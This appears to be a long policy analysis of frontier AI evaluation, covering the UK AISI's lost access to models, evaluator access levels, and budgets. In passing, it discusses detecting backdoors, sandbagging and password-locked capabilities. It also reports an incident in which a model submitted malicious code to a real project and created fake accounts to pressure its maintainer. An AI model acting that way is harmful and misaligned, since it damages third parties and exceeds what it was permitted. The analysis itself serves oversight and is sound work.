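On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The Telegraph attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

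*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the figure of 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. It therefore measures how long the public knew about the problem. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days by the second report.

It is unclear when the White House made its request. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) dates it to late September and says Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 in response, but Anthropic had launched the model without giving AISI access more than three weeks earlier. Either the request was older than the reports suggest or Anthropic had another reason for restricting access. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which suggests an older request. But AISI got access to OpenAI's Astra in early September, so either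 the policy had exceptions or US agencies had already finished with that model.

The official gave two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Kommersant also cites President Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Unlike the official's reasons, which justify a delay, that objection would justify keeping AISI out permanently.

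### What AISI could not test

The loss was greatest for Mythos 5.1, because AISI could not even try the version that customers used. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House request covered these models too, but it is not publicly known which of them AISI had failed to test.

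An evaluator can still test a model after its public release, but will learn less about what it can do. Charnock and colleagues explain that safeguards in the released version hide the full extent of its abilities, and that usage limits may prevent the evaluator from doing enough runs for a reliable result. The results also come too late to inform the developer's decision to release the model, and people who want to misuse it can already try.

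Pre-deployment testing depends on having access to a model during the few days or weeks before its release. If an interruption covers that period, testers lose the chance to warn before the release, however soon access returns. The 17-day interruption was minor, however, if measured only by the growth of ability. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 9 per cent in 17 days and 21 per cent in 40.

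AISI had also paused its own highest-risk cyber tests until 1 October, so it could not have run them before the launch even with full access to Mythos 5.1. It could still have tested the model's abilities in biology or run less dangerous cyber tests.

AISI regained access in practice, at least at OpenAI. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November, a month after the reversal, which let it publish the Zero Energy results. If the request had still been in force and US agencies had not finished by then, Britain's clearest cyber warning of the year would have come later or not at all.

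### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators seldom get everything they need, even when a developer invites them to test a model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels to describe an evaluator's access to the model itself. With black-box access, an evaluator can put questions to the model and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view.

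| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers, including from versions without refusal training or from earlier in training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training; standing instructions and tools; brief statements about the developer's own tests; design of the safety filters | At least 20 |
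| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each possible next word, control over how the model picks among them, and the filters' responses | All of AL1, plus the settings used in the released product and detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus the model's internal calculations, training towards any goal the evaluator chooses, and the filters themselves | All of AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and rules for employees' access | More than 20 |

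AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 would suit a release that brings a significant jump in ability, and AL3 would suit one where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what it could do, so the model fits the description for AL3 well. But Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators having white-box access to a closed model.

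Developers have granted parts of AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of the design and known weaknesses. Testing time was more limited, with outside evaluators getting one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and AISI and Apollo Research less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four working days, a fifth of the time that even AL1 requires.

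### Which missed alarms each level prevents

AL1 deals with the simplest kind of missed alarm, in which a model refuses a task it could do. Evaluators can use a version without refusal training and switch off the filters. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it refused or held back rather than failed. But they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on their skill at elicitation. Black-box testing is also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

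With AL2, evaluators can train the model further on the dangerous task, which can bring out an ability that no prompt would. This method worked on the "password-locked" models. AL2 also lets evaluators make some measurements with far fewer attempts. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question 2 per cent of the time. An evaluator who can only prompt the model has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of seeing no correct answer in 50 attempts. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read off the 2 per cent after asking once. Seeing the probabilities helps less with a long cyber attack, because a model could succeed in many ways and nobody can list the right words beforehand.

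AL3 is meant for finding abilities that questioning the model would not reveal. An evaluator can alter the model's internal calculations to see whether a hidden ability appears, or look for internal patterns associated with deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). On models whose weights are public, such methods have been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging. No one has tested whether they would work as well on the leading closed models.

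More information and time prevent other errors. If the developer describes its own tests, an outside team can find the gaps and concentrate on them. In one to three weeks, a team can do little more than run tests it already has. It needs longer to design new ones, fix broken tools and repeat failed runs. Charnock and colleagues say AL2 comes with longer testing periods, but they set the same four-week minimum for it as for AL1. That may be too short for AL2, because preparing training data and retraining the model add work.

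The three kinds of access can partly make up for one another. A short test yields more if the evaluators can see the model's probabilities, because they need fewer runs. But a backdoor may be very hard to find without access to the model's internals, no matter how much time and documentation the evaluators have.

### What more access costs the developer

Each level also gives a careless or malicious evaluator more to leak. At AL1, someone could use the version without refusal training to plan a real attack. At AL2, the word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, such as its size, and leaked tricks that get past the filters would help attackers. At AL3, an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. People who test for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

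Charnock and colleagues think existing precautions can handle most of these security risks. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or in a secure room on its premises. Accounts can expire automatically and logs can record who opened what. They judge that developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risk. That seems right for leaks of the weights, which need not leave the developer's servers, but it is less certain for leaks of methods, because evaluators can remember them.

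The precautions take staff time, and the people who know how to set them up are often busy with the release. A developer can appoint one person to deal with the evaluators, and with common standards the two sides would not have to negotiate the terms each time.

Delay is harder to avoid. Google DeepMind releases a main model every 47 days on average, and a full test of 20 working days takes 28 calendar days, or 60 per cent of that interval. An evaluator that fully tested every main model from three developers releasing at that pace would have nearly two tests under way on average. A developer may also keep changing its model during the four weeks of testing and release a different version from the one tested.

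### What the rules require

The European Union has the most specific terms. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code accepts three standards for what is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

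For most serious risks, the code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate. Where the risk and the method require it, evaluators should also get the training data, the model's standing instructions and earlier test results. They must be able to check whether safeguards withstand attacks. For continued monitoring after release, developers must provide the versions with the fewest safeguards and the model's reasoning.

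The code also calls for adequate staff and resources, but Charnock and colleagues give a number only for time. The earlier estimates for ruling out a 5 per cent success rate on a cyber range ran from $9,900 to $147,500, so a developer could offer the lower sum, an evaluator could ask for the higher one, and both could call their figure adequate. The code also doesn't give AISI in particular the right to test anything.

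AISI depends entirely on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. The government had a cybersecurity bill before Parliament in October. The amendments that Butcher describes would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, but would not give AISI access to models.

American testing is also voluntary, at least formally. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release. It also says CAISI has renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. In late June, OpenAI executives said the voluntary 30-day process in that month's executive order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

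OpenAI nonetheless agreed to the government's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold) reports that the company agreed to offer the model first to a small number of government-approved partners. This was about two weeks after the export controls had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that has just seen this happen to a rival will hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models.

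American developers' binding duties are more about disclosing information than giving outsiders access to models. The president's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators took part, but a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider tested the model.

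### Who should test first

There is a reasonable case for letting the American government have access first. A model that finds thousands of unknown flaws in common software is valuable to an intelligence service, and AISI works closely with the NCSC, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. American officials may want to repair their own systems before even a close ally learns what the model can break into. Outside testing can also cause damage directly. AISI (2026) found that in its July incident Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

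But testing in sequence takes time that developers are unlikely to give. If American agencies used the full 30 days and AISI then took 20 working days, the developer would wait 58 days, longer than Google DeepMind's average interval between models. Most companies would release the model before AISI had finished. If the two tested at the same time, the wait would be 30 days. Charnock and colleagues cite a pre-deployment test that both sides ran jointly in 2024. American officials could still ask AISI to hold back its results until they had secured their own systems.

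Shutting AISI out also removes a second team that might catch what the first one missed. AISI could publish its results, but in June the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own. If CAISI alone had tested the September models, outsiders might never have learned what it found.

The American review would also have had gaps. White House officials told developers in August that they planned to review only closed models, according to giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Testing before release matters even more for open-weight models, because they cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded them.

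Developers want to protect their secrets and release on time, but they also gain from having evaluators confirm that their safeguards work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government-limited release of GPT-5.6 was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, spies have easier ways to get at the models than through AISI's test account, although each extra account adds some risk of a leak.

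### Permission and time

According to Stan, Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but that funding did not get it access to Mythos 5.1. A larger budget would have paid for more specialists and computing, but AISI could not buy access to the model. Money can make permission easier to get, by paying for secure rooms, vetted staff and a good record of keeping secrets, but it cannot stop a government from overruling a developer that wants to share. It also cannot fully replace time before a release. More staff can run more tests at once, but they still need days to see the first results, work out what went wrong and design a better test. Even METR, which had eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, needed the company's consent to publish most of its best evidence.

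A British law could require developers to submit models to AISI before selling them in Britain. This would help AISI get access when a company is reluctant, but much less when the US government restricts it. If another export order like June's conflicted with the British requirement, the developer would probably keep the model out of Britain. British companies then could not use it, including to defend their own networks, and AISI still would not have tested it.

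Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it do more research on verification and help build a British industry of private evaluators, who could adopt its free testing software, Inspect, as their standard tool. Both measures would keep AISI useful during another interruption, but it still could not tell ministers what an unreleased model can do. Open-weight models are the only advanced ones AISI can test in depth without anybody's permission, and they are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

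## What evaluation receives and what model development costs

AISI has a planned budget of £60 million (about $80 million) for the 2026/27 financial year. Anthropic spent more than that on computing on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. This comparison is a poor guide to whether AISI has enough money, because some of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers, AISI does research as well as testing, and testing a model need not cost as much as developing it.

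### What evaluators receive

In its research plans (DSIT, 2025), AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. According to a footnote, the money is meant to "maintain current operations", but if prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 per cent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. DSIT describes all these figures as a guide, so actual spending may differ.

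The government then changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI. The Treasury did not say what period this money covers, although it gave the funding for another item in the package, research on jobs, as £10 million per year. AISI will have £100 million a year if the £120 million covers the three financial years from April 2027, £90 million a year if it covers four years starting with the current one, or £180 million in a single year if the government spends it all in that year. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the whole package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million, so AISI's share is at most about a sixth.

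Besides testing, AISI spends money on its own research into solutions and has provided more than £15 million in grants. Some of its income comes from the companies it tests. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as intended.

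American figures are older and much smaller. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) reported that the US institute, now CAISI, had at most $10 million for fiscal 2024/25. The paper also compared other countries' institutes, assuming that the European Union's initial budget covered five years because no period was available. IFP's later cost estimate for CAISI is a proposal, so it should not be counted with these budgets.

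Non-profit evaluators do some of the most important work, but the cost of a single project is easier to estimate than the cost of a year's work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's time. At the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for specialists on Zero Energy, that comes to about $80,000. Philanthropic grants, such as those in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, are also awarded per project.

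The table converts pounds at $1.34, the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| Recipient | Period | Amount | In dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, planned budget | 2025/26 | £66 million | $89 million | DSIT |
| AISI, planned budget | Each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | $80.5 million | DSIT |
| AISI, additional money | Not stated | £120 million | $161 million | HM Treasury |
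| AISI's Alignment Project, from OpenAI | Single pledge | £5.6 million | $7.5 million | UK government |
| US institute, now CAISI | Fiscal 2024/25 | At most $10 million | $10 million | Center for AI Policy |
| Projects in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Six months to two years | $200,000 to $5 million each | The same | Open Philanthropy |

These rows should not be added because they cover different years and lengths of time, and some of the money pays for research instead of evaluation.

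### What developers spend

The best data on a developer's costs come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before its planned sale of shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. This includes both building models and running them for customers.

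Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of this computing served customers. If research and development used all the rest, it used about $6 billion of computing in six months. This is the closest available figure to a development cost, but it leaves out researchers' pay.

The filing also allows an upper estimate. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting the third of computing costs that might have gone to serving customers leaves $14 billion. Some of that paid for sales, administration and other work besides building models. Development therefore probably cost between $6 billion and $14 billion over the half-year.

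Anthropic's filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, about $72.4 billion of which came from revaluing financial instruments such as notes that convert into shares. These instruments became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as an expense, so the net loss is no guide to spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company's cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

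Spending has kept rising. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing has tripled each year. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 per cent, which implies total costs of about $15 billion.

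The only recent figures for OpenAI cover the whole company. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. This implies total costs of about $21 billion, which cover model development along with the computing that answers ChatGPT users' questions, marketing, administration and other expenses. An adjusted loss also leaves out some costs, and companies differ in which ones. At Anthropic, research computing made up about 35 per cent of operating costs in the first half of the year. If the share were the same at OpenAI, its research computing would have cost about $7.3 billion for the quarter. This is only a rough guess, because the two companies have different customers and may divide their computing differently.

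| Cost | Period | Amount | Is it development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, R&D computing | First half of 2026 | About $6 billion | Yes, but without pay |
| Anthropic, all computing and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | Partly |
| Anthropic, all operating costs | First half of 2026 | $17 billion | Partly |
| Anthropic, all computing and infrastructure | Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Partly |
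| Anthropic, all adjusted costs | Third quarter of 2026 | About $15 billion | Partly |
| OpenAI, all adjusted costs | Third quarter of 2026 | About $21 billion | Partly |

The larger sums reported in the news are promises or other companies' investments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Some of those contracts last 20 years, and much of the capacity will serve customers. Mowshowitz and Downing give a total of about $800 billion, which may include two items that Forlini lists separately, up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in data-centre rent. Adding these to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion.

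Worldwide investment in data centres is an even worse stand-in for spending on model development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, for research, training and customers combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

### Several ratios from the same budget

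Dividing Anthropic's annual research computing by AISI's budget gives

($8.945 billion × 2/3 × 2) / $80.5 million ≈ 148

The factor of 2/3 excludes customers' computing, and the factor of 2 converts the half-year figure to a full year. If research used just over half of the computing, the minimum consistent with "most", the ratio would be about 110 to 1. With the upper estimate of $14 billion per half-year, it would be about 350 to 1.

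Broader measures of developers' spending produce much larger numbers.

| Compared with AISI's £60 million | Working | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D computing | $5.96 billion × 2 / $80.5 million | 150 to 1 |
| Anthropic's operating costs | $16.98 billion × 2 / $80.5 million | 420 to 1 |
| All costs of Anthropic and OpenAI | ($15 billion + $20.9 billion) × 4 / $80.5 million | 1,800 to 1 |
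| Anthropic's future commitments | $542 billion / $80.5 million | 6,700 to 1 |

The last ratio is wrong because it divides up to 20 years of contracts by one year of AISI's budget. The third is calculated correctly but compares evaluation with running two large businesses. Only the first comes close to comparing evaluation with development, and it still has faults. AISI tests models from several developers, so comparing it with Anthropic alone makes its budget look larger than it is. But AISI is only one of several bodies that test Anthropic's models.

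The change over time matters more than any of these numbers, because using the same definition throughout cancels out some of their faults. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on all its computing. At an annual rate, that was 53 times AISI's budget for 2025/26. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had risen to about 500 times. Nearly all of the increase came from growth in Anthropic's spending, with a little from the cut to AISI's budget.

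The additional £120 million will slow this trend only briefly. If AISI has £100 million a year instead of £60 million, its budget rises by two-thirds. Computing that quadruples every year grows by that much in about four and a half months. The growth might stop if developers ran out of money, but *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

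### Developers' own teams and free computing

All these ratios leave out the evaluation that developers do themselves, and most companies do not disclose its cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives one clue to its possible scale, reporting the company's own estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. If that week was typical of the third quarter, and research still used two-thirds of all computing, safety work used about $400 million of computing in three months (6 per cent of $6.7 billion), or $1.6 billion a year.

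Safety work goes well beyond capability evaluation and may include research on how models reason, training them to behave well and building filters. But if Anthropic spent even a twentieth of that $1.6 billion on testing for dangerous capabilities, the computing for those tests would cost as much as AISI's entire planned budget. An estimate of total evaluation spending that leaves out internal teams could therefore be much too low. The public may not be able to rely on Anthropic's tests, though, because the company decides what to test and which results to publish.

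The 6 per cent comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measurements that would let outsiders follow how fast AI is developing. It also covers how much of Anthropic's research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. If other developers published their computing use in the same way, with evaluation as a separate line, nobody would need to guess that evaluation's share is a twentieth. Figures for one week a year would not be enough, because a company could choose a week just before a release, when it does the most testing.

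The funding figures also leave out free computing, such as METR's use of Anthropic's models. The largest recent example is the up to £200 million in model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered for Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is providing £100 million for the lab.

Credits cost the giver much less than their face value. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used less than $3 billion of computing to serve customers, who paid $16.3 billion, so each dollar of sales required less than about 18 cents of computing. If the lab's credits have the same margin, £200 million of them would cost the companies less than £37 million to provide. OpenAI's margin may be different, and a developer short of computing also gives up other uses of that capacity. Even so, counting the credits at full price would probably overstate their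 cost to the companies several times over.

Credits can be worth less to the recipient than the same amount of cash, because they can be spent only on the giver's models. They help an evaluator that lacks money for test runs almost as much as cash would, but they do very little for one that lacks specialists to build the tests. On Zero Energy, the estimated cost of specialists was more than 40 times that of the successful runs, so free computing would have saved AISI very little.

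### Should testing grow with development?

The Center for AI Policy argued in 2024 that America's investment in safety "simply doesn't match its investment in advancement". It compared the American institute with its counterparts abroad and with private AI investment in each country. It also pointed out that the broadcaster Fox paid Tom Brady, a retired American football player, nearly four times the institute's $10 million in funding each year. That comparison makes the funding look small, but it doesn't show how much a good test costs.

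A better argument for tying the budgets together is that development creates work for evaluators. More money lets companies release more models and improve them faster, and faster improvement makes tests obsolete sooner. Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of specialists, so evaluators may have to match rising salaries. Better-funded models may also need more expensive tests, because tests with a low computing limit can miss some of their ability. If the evaluation budget were a fixed share of development spending, it would rise automatically, and evaluators would not have to prove each new danger to a finance ministry after it appeared.

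Some researchers want such shares for safety work as a whole. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project for minimum shares of computing for customers and for transparent safety research. It then models where extra computing for safety should come from, assuming a company divides its computing between customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, taking computing from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to develop before each one arrives, but people are exposed to the risk at every stage for longer and customers wait longer for better services.

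In Gan's baseline simulation, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Gan also tested giving safety a constant share of computing. Choosing among the tested shares before anybody knows how well safety research will work loses little, unless that research also makes models more capable.

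The simulation supports spending more on safety early, but it is less informative about testing. In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces danger, whereas a test reduces danger only if somebody acts on the result. Gan's exception also applies to some tests, because a hard benchmark shows developers where a model is weak and gives them something to train on.

The opposing argument is that a detector need not cost a fixed share of what it watches. A smoke alarm costs the same whether it hangs over cheap furniture or an art collection. A simple model of testing costs shows how far this applies:

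annual cost = T × b + M × n × c

Here T is the number of tests built in a year, b is the cost of building one, M is the number of models tested, n is the number of runs per model and c is the cost of a run. Suppose an evaluator builds three ranges and runs 20 models 59 times each. At the earlier figures of $310,000 a range and $2,500 a run, building costs $930,000 and running costs $2.95 million, for a total of about $3.9 million. This covers one kind of cyber test, not a whole programme.

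If developers spend four times as much on training the same 20 models, the evaluation cost in this formula does not have to rise. The cost of running evaluations doubles if developers release twice as many models, and the cost of building them doubles if tests become too easy twice as fast. Even if both happen, the total rises only from $3.9 million to $7.8 million, while development costs have quadrupled.

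The weakness in this argument is that c, the cost of a run, could rise with development spending if stronger models use more computing or if evaluators need to train larger models further to bring out their abilities. The evidence is mixed. An attempt at The Last Ones by Mythos Preview could cost up to $12,500, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved the much harder Zero Energy for a median of $168, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Tests that take people weeks are also expensive to calibrate, regardless of computing costs.

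A strictly proportional rule would also lead to absurd budgets. If AISI's £66 million had to quadruple every year to match the growth in Anthropic's computing, it would reach about £17 billion in 2029/30 (£66 million × 4⁴). DSIT plans to give UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research, just under £10 billion that year. Even if AISI's budget only had to triple every year, to match OpenAI's computing, it would reach £5.3 billion. Evaluators could not find enough specialists or useful tests to spend that much money on.

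It makes more sense to work out which tests are needed and price them, then ask whether another pound would prevent enough harm. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a model enables $200 billion of damage, at the scale that Shevlane and colleagues considered in 2023. Doubling AISI's planned budget would cost another $80.5 million. The extra money would pay for itself if it raised the chance of preventing that damage by

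$80.5 million / (0.05 × $200 billion) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The 5 per cent is an assumption, and at 1 per cent the required improvement would be about 4 percentage points. Under either assumption, the calculation can justify a much larger testing budget regardless of what developers spend. It can also show that testing has become a poor use of money, since a better test may barely raise the chance of prevention if nobody is ready to act on a warning.

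A government should therefore compare its spending on tests with its spending on defence. Alongside AISI's £120 million, the October package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. That is about £2.50 for defence for every additional pound for AISI. Nobody knows whether this is the right balance, but spending too little on either would reduce the value of the other.

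The ratio of development spending to an evaluator's budget is still useful for deciding when to review that budget. When the ratio grows ninefold in little over a year, the old estimate of what testing costs is probably out of date and should be redone. The new estimate may justify doubling the budget rather than increasing it ninefold.

### When developers pay for testing

Developers have the money, and it seems fair that companies should pay to measure the risks they create. But an evaluator that depends on a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic was not paying METR, yet it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A paid evaluator would have had even more to lose by disclosing the removal.

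OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project equals about 8 per cent of AISI's planned budget for 2025/26. The money supports outside research and does not pay AISI to test OpenAI's models. AISI published Zero Energy results that showed how dangerous two OpenAI models could be, so there is no sign that the money softened its findings. But if a research programme comes to rely on such gifts, AISI's managers could become cautious without anyone asking them to. The Biosecurity Lab may be more exposed to this risk, because its credits could be worth twice as much as its government funding.

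Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. These evaluators will check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the 6 per cent. Using several organisations should help, because a company would find it harder to replace all of them after an unwelcome finding. The evaluators also need contracts that the company cannot end early and control over what they publish.

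A levy would remove more of the dependence. Every large developer would pay a public body, which would choose the evaluators and set the scope of their work. About 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's research computing bill in the first half of 2026 would have covered six months of AISI's planned budget. If several developers shared the cost, the rate would be lower.

A levy could also use a ratio to divide the bill without letting it determine the budget. The public body could first price the tests it needs, then charge developers according to how much each spends on research computing. The rate would fall if that spending grew faster than the cost of testing. Companies could try to reduce their share by labeling research computing as computing for customers, so the body would need to inspect their records. The levy would also have to be compulsory, because a developer that could stop paying after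 a bad result would have the same power over evaluators as before.

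## Pricing a full evaluation programme: the estimate for the US centre

A government can set an evaluator's budget by listing the work it wants done and pricing it, rather than tying the budget to what developers spend. The Institute for Progress (IFP) did this for CAISI in 2026. It calculated that CAISI had about $15 million a year, and would need $26 million to run as a limited centre or $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. The $84 million is a reasonable estimate of staff costs, but a full testing programme would probably cost more.

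The list of tasks comes mainly from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose recommendations have no legal force. A limited centre would write basic standards and test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. An equipped centre would test more models more often, study how other countries use AI, and work closely with industry and the intelligence agencies.

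Congress provided $10 million of the $15 million. The other $5 million was half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which was spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's allocation in November at $10 million a year.

### How the $84 million adds up

IFP groups the work into four workstreams. The costs in this table are IFP's, and the numbers of posts are a calculation from them.

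| Workstream | Cost per year | Posts implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

Each post costs about $350,000. IFP starts from $195,200, the top of the ordinary civil service pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover NIST's other internal costs. The four sums are almost exact multiples of the resulting cost per post, so IFP evidently began with a headcount for each workstream.

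The other $32 million pays for support staff and three percentage additions. IFP adds 10 per cent to personnel costs for overhead. It then adds 10 per cent of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent for computing. If P is the cost of all personnel, including support staff, the full budget is

P × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 × P

A budget of $84 million therefore implies $64.7 million for personnel, or about 185 posts. Overhead comes to $6.5 million, contracts and grants to $7.1 million, and computing to $5.7 million.

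This reconstruction has more support staff than IFP describes. It leaves about 36 support posts for 148 others, or one for every four, whereas IFP says it used between six and ten technical staff for each support post, in line with AISI and METR. At those ratios the centre would need 15 to 25 support posts and would cost $74 million to $79 million. IFP may have applied the ratio to each team and rounded up, and it describes the total as "up to" $84 million. It also acknowledges that its flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The discrepancy is at most 12 per cent of the budget, which is less than the effect of some of the budget's assumptions.

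With the additions, each post costs about $456,000. At that price, $10 million would pay for 22 posts, $15 million for 33 and $26 million for 57.

### Tests that wear out

IFP would hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work, such as running the tests, because it expects that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". That expectation already looks wrong in cybersecurity. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, and the first models to solve it did so in every run they completed.

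The number of tests a centre can keep in use depends on how long each one stays useful. Suppose half of the 70 posts for evaluations and standards build tests, and each test takes five people five months, as assumed earlier for Zero Energy. The team would finish about 17 tests a year. If each test stayed useful for five years, the centre would eventually have about 84 in use. If each stayed useful for only six months, the centre would never have more than about eight to cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden backdoors and foreign models.

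On this account, the $84 million would be enough for the first year, because it pays for all 70 posts. It would fall short later, when the engineers are supposed to move to running tests but still have to build replacements for them. If IFP was counting on 35 engineers to move, the centre would have to hire 35 other people for about $16 million a year, raising the budget to about $100 million.

Some of the work lasts longer. A secure test environment can host successive ranges, and a measurement of how well experts do a task stays useful as long as the task does. IFP also expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their help reduces CAISI's costs, but not necessarily total government spending.

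### Elicitation and human trials

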